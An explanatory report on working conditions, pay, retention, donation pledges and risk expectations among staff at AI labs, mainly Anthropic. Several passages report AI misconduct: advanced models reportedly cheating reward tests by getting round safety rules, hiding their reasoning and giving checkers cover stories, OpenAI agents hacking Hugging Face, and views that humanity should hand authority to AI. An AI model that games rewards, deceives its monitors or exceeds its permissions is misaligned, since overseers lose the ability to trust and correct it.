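Lab staff report very long hours, even with AI doing so much of the work. In the best observational study of why this happens, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of Berkeley's Haas School of Business followed an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months in 2025. The company is not known to be a frontier lab. They visited two days a week, followed its internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews, publishing their findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026.

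The company offered staff AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. Those who used them worked faster, took on more kinds of task and let work spread into more of the day. Product managers and designers began writing code, which engineers then had to review and repair. Some employees sent the AI a prompt during lunch, or just before leaving their desks so that it could work while they were away. These small, voluntary steps added up to more work. The study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out other causes, such as a busy year. Still, staff developed some of the same habits at a company without Anthropic's mission or OpenAI's rivals, which suggests that the tools encourage them almost anywhere.

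Automating part of a job is also likely to create more work. Suppose an engineer spends 60% of her week writing code and 40% deciding what to build and checking the result. If AI did all the writing instantly, she could do her old job in two days, or she could work the full week and finish two and a half times as many projects, spending all her time deciding and checking. A lab in a race will want the second option, and once her colleagues have taken it, her old output will look like two days' work. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Staff also start on harder problems as soon as a new model arrives.

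Checking has become the main limit on output. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, said "coding is no longer the bottleneck". An engineer or researcher at Anthropic would need 424 hours to read everything their agents produce in a week (168 hours). Engineers' code commits (saved sets of changes) have risen about fivefold since December 2025. If their working hours haven't increased, engineers can give each commit, on average, at most about a fifth of the attention they used to.

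Anthropic has responded by having Claude review every proposed code change. The company calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the October study, reports that engineers delete or reverse code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

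Agents also need supervision while they work. By August 2026, agents directed by staff were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked, and for 19 hours in the research departments. Three agents working side by side for an hour count as three hours, so this doesn't mean six times the output. Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person to reply. An engineer compared them to small children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. Some engineers have built more agents to sort the requests.

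Wilmers and colleagues call this management of agents "meta-work". It rose from 10% to 22% of staff's sessions with Claude in a year. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings, partly because the company grew.

### Choosing problems and judging results

Researchers who no longer write code now describe their work as choosing which problems are worth working on and judging whether the results can be trusted. In *When AI builds itself*, an employee who hadn't written any code for about five months called the change "a crazy adventure". Another wrote that humans now have the ideas, and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. Anthropic says "research taste and judgment" is the skill that remains human "for now".

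Someone today who says "I choose the problems" is giving a flattering account of the job, and it may leave out dull parts such as an afternoon spent answering agents' questions. The accounts of Diana Forsythe's subjects also left out the dull parts of their work.

The boundary between the work staff keep and the work they give to Claude has already moved. In August 2025 engineers kept design and planning for themselves, though many called the limit a "moving target", and planning had grown from 1% to 10% of their Claude Code use in six months. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Each time, staff say that the part they have kept matters most, which may be true, but they would probably say the same about whatever part they had kept.

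Anthropic has tried to measure the models' judgement directly. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had made a poor choice, showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% the following April. In 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Because the first set was selected for human mistakes, the test shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than the researchers.

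In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, though their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. That division of labour closely fits the researchers' account of their role, but it leaves little for most of them to do, because a lab needs far fewer people to choose questions than it used to need for answering them.

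Company leaders don't expect the arrangement to last. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to become the whole job and makes people ten times as productive. That holds only while there is a 10% that AI can't do. But a month later he argued that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

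Staff seem to agree with the gloomier forecast. In an August 2026 survey, 1,334 Anthropic employees (sample size from Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*) expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work within four years. The figure for American workers in general was 28%, according to 凤凰网.

People could keep the job of choosing problems even after models become better at it, because a company may want a person to answer for the decision. One engineer in the 2025 study already expected to be accountable for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". But someone who can't follow the work may have little control over it, even if they take the blame. An employee quoted in the June article described days when everything runs smoothly and "nothing I do matters", and other days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

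## Money, loyalty and the mission

An engineer at Anthropic who expects AI to do most of her work within four years has a good reason to want shares as well as a salary. She may also believe in the company's mission. In 2021 these motives would have conflicted, because Anthropic was an unproven start-up and Google paid well. Since Anthropic's record stock market listing in November 2026, both have been reasons to take the job and keep it.

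The motives are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. A researcher who turns down a much larger offer from a lab she distrusts, or resigns before most of her shares vest, is giving up money for something else. One who goes to whichever lab offers the highest pay probably doesn't think the labs' missions differ much. Real moves are rarely this clear, because a rival usually offers a different job as well as different pay.

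### Meta's offers and the response

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to recruit many researchers for a new superintelligence lab, and Mark Zuckerberg approached some of them himself. In mid-June Sam Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta's chief technology officer denied, according to *Entrepreneur*. *Wired* then reported that Meta had made at least ten offers to people at OpenAI, worth as much as $300 million over four years and over $100 million in the first. Siegler, in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, concluded that the signing bonuses were probably exaggerated but that the overall packages were plausible. Unlike a signing bonus, a package spread over four years pays people to stay as well as to join.

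For comparison, the median chief executive of a large American company earned $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). According to Fortune (2025), Ruoming Pang, who ran an AI team at Apple, reportedly got $200 million over several years, while the best-paid research engineers at Meta earned up to $440,000 before bonuses and shares. Few people received offers like Pang's. A more typical senior engineer at Anthropic has a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000, plus shares, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

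Eight OpenAI researchers had left for Meta by the end of June. In a message quoted by Quartz, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said the company was "recalibrating" pay, and in August some employees received bonuses worth millions. In December he said on a podcast that Mark Zuckerberg had hand-delivered soup to people he wanted to hire (Roytburg, 2025).

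OpenAI was already paying its staff very well. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a report that OpenAI's stock-based pay grew more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue. The company had fewer than 3,000 employees that year, so the average was at least $1.5 million, though star researchers probably received much more and most people less.

Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, he said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented people whom Meta hadn't approached, and that his staff were staying anyway. A person familiar with Anthropic's hiring told Axios that the company doesn't negotiate pay with new recruits either. The policy saves money and suits a company that wants people to come for the mission.

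Staff who turned Meta down in 2025 gave up a guaranteed gain, and some may have done it for the mission. But they also kept their Anthropic shares. The company's valuation was $183 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and about $1.5 trillion at its listing. The share price rose proportionally less than the valuation because Anthropic issued new shares, but some who stayed are probably richer than they would have been at Meta. They couldn't have known this at the time, though many must have hoped for it.

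The most famous refusal is a poor example of loyalty. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down $1.5 billion from Meta, which called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous" (Particle.news' *Meta Lands AI Prodigy for $250M as Top Researcher Rejects $1.5B Offer*). That October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was joining Meta after all.

A year after the recruiting war, high pay had clearly attracted people without reliably keeping them. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that several of Meta's prized recruits had left quickly, some for OpenAI. Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, news broke that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Someone who already has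 tens of millions of dollars gains little from more, so another lab can win them over with something other than pay.

Researchers told Axios that they also cared about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. These motives are distinct from both money and the mission, and a scientist in any field might change universities for a better laboratory. Axios also quotes a recruiter who attributed the moves partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world". The second motive is closer to the labs' self-narratives, though the recruiter's description is less flattering.

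### Who stays and who leaves

Two companies have published figures that allow a comparison between labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and so has an interest in how the industry looks, measured how many employees were still at each lab two years after joining. Its figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical staff. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies and counted how many people each company hired for every one who left.

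| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire, an investor) | Technical hires per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

We can learn little about the labs today from SignalFire's figures. Anthropic had about 85 employees in early 2023, so its two-point lead over DeepMind in retention amounts to about two people. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. It expected some of this, because Anthropic was the fashionable new start-up and DeepMind had many long-serving staff. SignalFire (2026) gives no newer retention figures for the labs, but notes that their mix of jobs increasingly resembles that of large technology companies.

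Zeki's ratio has a different flaw, because it makes fast-growing companies look better. If a lab doubles its hiring, the ratio doubles even if people leave at the same rate. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Anthropic's technical staff has grown by an average of 152% a year, and OpenAI's by 97%. If each lab started the year with 100 researchers and engineers, Anthropic's 22 hires per leaver would imply about 7 departures, and OpenAI's 5.7 would imply about 21. These numbers are approximate, since the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025. Still, Anthropic does seem to lose a smaller proportion of its technical staff, so fast growth doesn't fully explain its higher ratio.

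Belief in the mission could explain the high retention, but so could shares that employees expected to rise. People who joined recently have also had little time to leave. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026).

DeepMind may be the best evidence that a change of mission can drive people away. It had about 12 hires per leaver in the second quarter of 2023, just as Google was merging it with Google Brain. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before then "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and suddenly had to build products for Google. Thirteen of the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, the protein-folding system behind DeepMind's Nobel Prize, have left. One of them is John Jumper,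 who shared the prize and went to Anthropic in June 2026. These people missed open-ended science, a mission that has little to do with protecting humanity from AI.

But current and former staff also mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet gone public. Of those who left DeepMind over the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Leavers probably weren't motivated only by wanting a careful lab, since so many chose Meta, or only by immediate cash, since more went to Anthropic than to Meta.

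### What an employee gives up by leaving

Someone who leaves a company usually loses any shares that haven't vested. In a hypothetical case, an engineer receives 10,000 Anthropic shares that vest evenly over four years, and she leaves after one year. She keeps 2,500 shares and loses 7,500. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, and in early December they closed at $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The table rounds this to $120, about 45% above the offer price, and ignores tax.

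| | Shares | At $83 | At $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps | 2,500 | $207,500 | $300,000 |
| She loses | 7,500 | $622,500 | $900,000 |

The rise in share price added $277,500 to what she would lose by leaving, although nothing about her job or the mission had changed. The shares had also fallen to $73.85 in late November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Between that low and early December, the value of her unvested shares rose by roughly a year's salary.

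How much she loses also depends on where she goes. In 2025 Meta's offers included compensation for shares that people forfeited at their old company, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. An engineer who moves to a rival on those terms may lose nothing, whereas one who resigns in protest and joins a non-profit loses the full $900,000. Unvested shares therefore give people who object to the whole industry more reason to stay than they give people who want a better offer. People who leave normally keep their vested shares, though OpenAI once threatened in its exit papers to cancel them for anyone who wouldn't promise not to criticise the company.

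Now suppose she had pledged two-thirds of her shares to charity, the proportion a recruiter once suggested to Ivan Vendrov. Of the 7,500 shares she loses by leaving, only 2,500 would have been hers to spend. At $120 a share, leaving costs her $300,000 instead of $900,000. A pledge like this should make it easier to resign on principle.

But the other 5,000 shares would have gone to charity, so her favourite causes lose $600,000. Anthropic also matches employees' donations of shares, one for one in the case of newer staff. If the match covered her whole pledge, the charities would lose another $600,000. In that case, leaving now would cost her and the charities $1.5 million in total, compared with $900,000 for a colleague who had pledged nothing. The pledge makes it easier for her to leave only to the extent that she is selfish. If she wants to do good with the money, the pledge gives her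 a stronger reason to stay, and she may not regard that reason as financial.

### The donation pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Amodei announced in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) reports that the share prospectus repeats the pledge for their shares in the company but describes it as a "voluntary, revocable" statement of intent. The founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give the money, and they could legally change their minds.

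At the offer price, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion. If the founders kept their promise in full, they would still have about $4 billion each on average, so they would still have a financial interest in Anthropic's success. They can also give away nearly all their shares without losing control. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company, and each founder can stay in that company by keeping just 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A separate trust can appoint most of the board. The pledge is good evidence that the founders aren't trying to get as rich as possible, but Vendrov worries about Anthropic's pursuit of power, which the pledge barely affects.

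About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, and TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion in shares. With 5,300 employees, that averages almost $9 million per participant, although a small group of early staff probably pledged most of it. Anthropic gives three shares for each one that longer-serving employees donate, but they still have to give up their own shares to get the match, which few would do if they only cared about money.

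It's too early to know how much of this will reach charities. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Some could therefore have given money before the listing. But after a listing, existing shareholders usually can't sell until a lockup period ends. Anthropic's lockup lasts up to 180 days for most shareholders and up to 365 for the founders, with some of their shares free earlier. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

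Employees can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for charitable gifts. They can't take the shares back, but the fund has no deadline for passing the money on. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier ones. But he said few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

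### Escaping the permanent underclass

Some people want a stake in a lab because they fear what will happen to those without one. In an interview with Truex, *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, the journalist Jasmine Sun explained the idea of a permanent underclass. If AI can do everything a worker can do for less money, people can no longer earn their way up. Those who own capital can hire machines and grow richer, while everyone else lives on welfare or does menial work. People would then stay in whatever class they were in when AI replaced them.

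Someone who believes this should want to own shares in AI companies, because they would do best in a future where her wages disappeared. If she works at a lab, her equity insures her against losing her income to the technology she helps build. Sun often hears people in their twenties say they have to take a job to escape the permanent underclass. She told 80,000 Hours that, according to a friend doing a PhD at Berkeley, about half of the friend's year had decided to graduate early to join AI labs and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get in. Sun has also seen independent writers and policy experts give up their work for jobs at labs.

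Sun describes the phrase "permanent underclass" as an "edgy joke" and doesn't think most people in Silicon Valley literally expect one. The investor Marc Andreessen has publicly called the idea crazy. But nearly everyone Sun knew in the industry expected AI to increase inequality and make it harder to get ahead. People can also joke about a fear they would be embarrassed to admit, especially when they already earn more than almost anyone else. After Sun wrote about the subject for the *New York Times*, many readers replied on Instagram that America already had an underclass and they were in it.

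Sun thinks fear of the underclass explains why so many people have moved to a few labs, but her evidence comes from conversations in her own social circle. Young people have always found reasons to want well-paid jobs, and the labs' pay and prestige alone might have been enough to attract them. She also suspects that people in AI overestimate how easily it will replace other workers, because they generalise from programming, where a computer can check whether the result works.

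Anyone with savings can now buy Anthropic shares, and could always buy Google's, but a job at a lab is a way to get a much larger stake. The engineer in the example would have needed $830,000 to buy her 10,000 shares at the offer price. In the world she fears, the difference between owning a few thousand dollars' worth of shares and a million dollars' worth could matter a great deal.

This motive also blurs the line between believers and people who come for the money. Someone who joins Anthropic to escape the underclass wants the shares, but she has to believe much of what the company says about how powerful AI will become, even if she doesn't share its concern for everyone else.

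### What pay can show now

Amodei seems unsure why people join. The earlier Axios report on the talent wars cites an unnamed source who said Amodei was worried that new recruits wanted the money more than the mission. Axios attributed a similar doubt to him in its report on the culture interview. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, possibly the same one, but the worry is reasonable. People who joined in 2021 accepted shares that might never be worth anything, whereas those who joined in August 2026 knew that a listing was probably close.

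Early staff had more chances to show they were sincere, because believing in the mission could require them to give something up. Someone with the same convictions who joins today gets a large salary and valuable shares, so an outsider can't distinguish her from a colleague who came for the money. New recruits therefore aren't necessarily greedier than the founders' friends were. A lab also can't learn much about its staff's motives from its retention rate while its share price is rising.

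The departures from Meta show that money alone can't keep researchers, and the donations show that many at Anthropic are willing to give some of their money away. Neither is good evidence of what most staff would do if the mission required them to give up their jobs. What they do after the lockup ends will be better evidence. By 17 May 2027 at the latest, most of Anthropic's employees will be free to sell their vested shares, and many could afford never to work again. If many then retired, that would suggest they had stayed for the shares. If many moved to lower-paid safety work elsewhere, they had probably believed in the mission but been unhappy with Anthropic. Those who stayed would have shown that they wanted something besides money, though it might be the mission, the computing power or the pleasure of the work.

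## What staff expect of the future and how they live with it

What Anthropic's staff expect of the future will partly determine what they do once they can sell their shares. The company asked them about their expectations in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports how 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults answered mostly the same questions. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so if it invited everyone, roughly a quarter of them answered.

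### Expectations about science and jobs

| | Anthropic staff | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| Say a task that suits AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that staff and the public see AI's present abilities in much the same way but disagree about the next four years. The researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model built at Anthropic to see how fast the American economy would be growing in 2030 if that person were right. The median growth rate was 5.4% a year for the public and 17.1% for staff. The economy would double in about 13 years at the public's rate and in under four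 and a half at the staff's. These figures depend on the model as much as on the answers, but the biggest reason for the difference was how much time people thought AI would save.

Staff may know more than the public, because they use AI all day and some of them see new models months before anyone else. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years. The proof makes the staff's answer look better than the public's. However, people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and perhaps more likely to fill in its survey. Staff who own shares also have a reason to hope that AI will change everything.

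In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff expect more automation than other people do, and they seem to conclude, as others would, that unemployment will rise, rather than that everyone will find a new job. Lab researchers told Jasmine Sun much the same off the record, and Dario Amodei says it in public.

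Their hopes are less widely shared. Many AI researchers Sun knows in San Francisco look forward to living on a basic income with unlimited leisure. She told 80,000 Hours that this idea is very unpopular with the American public because most people want a job. Many don't want to live forever either. She thinks researchers don't notice this because they mostly talk to each other.

### Personal estimates of catastrophe

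We can check in 2030 whether AI has made a Nobel-level discovery, but estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone are harder to check. If someone says 10% and we are all alive in ten years, they may still have been right. There are no past cases to calculate the figure from, so each estimate is a personal judgement, even when it comes from someone who knows the technology well.

Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade attracted the most attention because he leads alignment work at Anthropic and was staying there. Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team that same month, has long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, according to the Chinese business news report *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (Yicai, 2026). He said there were "no adults in the room". Jacob Coxon gave no number, but told the BBC there is "a strong chance"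 of AI ending humanity unless its development slows soon, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Engels, formerly Google DeepMind | more than 20% | people lose control of AI |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | AI turns out very badly |
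| Some lab researchers Sun knows | about 10% | AI kills everyone |
| Coxon, formerly Anthropic | "a strong chance" | humanity ends soon, if AI development doesn't slow |

Ranking these people by their numbers would be a mistake, because their forecasts cover different outcomes and conditions. If Engels thought that losing control of AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, his 20% would imply a 10% chance of extinction, and he and Hubinger would roughly agree. Amodei's "very badly" could include a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power, which most people would survive. Coxon's warning is conditional, so he could become much more optimistic if governments acted.

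Coxon's resignation post attributed similar fears to his colleagues. *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026) quotes the post's claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". That is about four years away, and "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. According to Yicai, Coxon also saw a difference between the two labs he knew. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the danger to civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood it well and raced anyway. Someone at OpenAI might reply that they had considered the danger and thought it was small.

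Staff with high estimates of the risk have more reason to publish them, so the public figures are probably higher than a poll of all lab employees would show. Nathan Lambert, who trains models at a non-profit, wrote in the week of the resignation that the views reaching the public were some of the most extreme (*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert, 2026). He thought fear spreads because it is the simplest story. Outside security experts were also calmer, and *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall) reports their argument that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. These experts know more than most AI researchers about how organisations control dangerous systems, though they may know less about what the next model will be able to do.

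Much better evidence than any of this would come from an anonymous survey that asked every employee of a lab for the chance of extinction by 2035 and published the full range of answers. Anthropic has shown that it can get more than a thousand replies.

### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

Some staff worry about models that already exist. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, although the models were not yet far better than people in virtually every field.

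The sources gave two technical reasons. First, labs improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded when it passes a test. A more capable model also gets better at earning the reward by cheating, for instance by getting round a safety rule. Second, researchers used to catch much of this cheating by reading the reasoning models write out before they answer, but the most advanced models now write out less of it and have sometimes produced a cover story for whoever is checking. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

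Some staff think the problems can be fixed, some want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Anthropic has a point, because the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models. But the same point supports the employees who want to stop training, since a model too dangerous to release may also be too dangerous to use internally.

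Two dozen sources is a large number for an article like this, but too few to establish what "many" means at companies with roughly 10,000 employees between them, and some of the sources may not work there. The article is better evidence that the argument is happening than that the doubters are a majority. Hubinger, at least, has made a similar complaint under his own name, writing in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

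### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

If a model became both safe and wiser than people, a lab would have to consider how much to let the model decide. Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She cited people familiar with internal discussions and didn't say how many employees held this view. These employees often compare handing over authority to using self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they argue, insisting on driving yourself endangers other people for no good reason.

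Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who said in February 2026 that people would really want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. In 2024 he expected AI systems to run research projects and give orders to humans, and his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from humans. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

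Rivals were already objecting, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that not everyone who expects one thinks it would be good. An employee who says "we will end up handing over control" may therefore be describing something she fears.

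Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*), and said AI must stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even with tasks, he would sometimes slow down or stop, for example if AI were building its successors without enough human supervision. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of product (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender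 human free will’*).

Axios stood by its article and told Castro that it had covered Anthropic's response at length. Amodei had pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he defended democratic control, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his previous remarks on the topic.

Most of those remarks fit his distinction. Running a laboratory or preventing a crash is a task, even if a large one. Distributing a country's resources is much closer to governing, though he presented it as a possibility, not a plan. Axios's phrase "free will" was also unhelpful, because the dispute is about who has authority, and nobody at Anthropic is known to want AI to control people's thoughts.

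The distinction has a weakness, though, because a society could hand over control one task at a time. A bank might let AI approve loans, and a ministry might let it draft the budget. Each decision to delegate could be sensible, but eventually the officials formally in charge may no longer understand what they are signing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will have no idea what is happening in finance, politics or science. Anthropic's engineers, who know more about AI than any parliament does, already can't read everything their agents produce.

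A few people want AI in charge for a different reason. At a conference workshop, a man told Sun that everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans, but he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AI would deserve the future more. Another influential person, on a walk with her, was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Unlike the employees in Mills's report, who want to hand over decisions because they expect people to benefit, these two didn't much mind whether people benefited.

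Sun calls such views "successionist-lite" and considers them niche. She doesn't think they are common in the labs, and she didn't say whether either man worked at one. Some of this may be showing off, as her interviewer suggested. She worries anyway, because it is hard to agree on any safety policy with someone who doesn't accept that humans should stay in control of their governments.

### Saving, children and careers

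There is very little public evidence about whether lab staff's expectations change how they live, for example whether they save less, put off having children, neglect their health or move somewhere remote. The best-known examples are of leaders and outsiders. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur that he could fly to. The disasters he had in mind included an engineered virus and nuclear war as well as an attack by AI. He has since become a father, but people have children for many reasons unrelated to forecasts. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants AI development to stop, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't pay into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. He doesn't work at a frontier lab, so his example doesn't show how people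 there behave.

Career decisions are better documented. Engels turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI to join the non-profit METR. Joe Benton, who had led Anthropic's research on how to supervise AI that is smarter than people, joined METR at about the same time. He said companies were racing to build such AI and "we may not survive" (in Yicai's Chinese, 我们可能无法幸存于此). Both men explained their decisions publicly. Fear may also draw people into the labs, but the evidence is mostly Sun's anecdotes about young workers who wanted to escape the permanent underclass.

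An ordinary private life is weak evidence that someone doesn't mean what they say. An engineer of 30 might agree with Hubinger that there is a 10% chance of everyone dying within ten years. That is about five times an American's usual risk of dying in their thirties, so she has good reason to be frightened. But there is still a 90% chance that she will need a pension, so she might save only a little less each month, and nobody would notice. She also can't lower the risk by changing her habits, as she could with a heart condition.

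A worried engineer's expectations about work should affect her more than her fear of extinction. If AI can do 80% of her job by 2030, her salary may not last, and she should save as much as she can while she has it. Although the possibility of extinction is a reason to spend money now, she thinks unemployment is much more likely, so having large savings is consistent with her beliefs.

Some people cope by joking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, parodied the farewell messages people post when they leave AI companies. In his parody, which 不懂经 quotes in Chinese, the departing employee has stared into the endless night and seen shapes there, reminds everyone to be kind to each other, and is leaving to study philosophy. Sun thinks jokes like these are a "release valve" for things people feel they can't say.

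### Leave, counselling and burnout

On 22 September the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had taken leave or had counselling because of psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter attributed this to intense testing before model releases and to how fast the technology was spreading and improving. A Korean account, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (ETNews, 2026), refers to "AI developers" in its headline and reports complaints of anxiety and exhaustion among people who build AI as well as those who test it. But the leave the four sources described was at the institute, whose staff don't build the models.

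The institute is a useful comparison because its employees have no financial stake in the models they test and no launch of their own to work towards. Some of the distress must therefore come from something other than a lab's pay or internal competition. They also have less reason to feel guilty. Overwork and fear are harder to separate there, because when a powerful new model arrives, testers have to work through the weekend and may be frightened by what they find.

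At the labs, the evidence for overwork is the strongest of the three. The former OpenAI employee who described 70-hour weeks complained about crisis meetings and harsh reviews, not about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines partly for her health, then chose to work on AI that improves AI. Someone worn out mainly by fear of the technology would be unlikely to choose that job.

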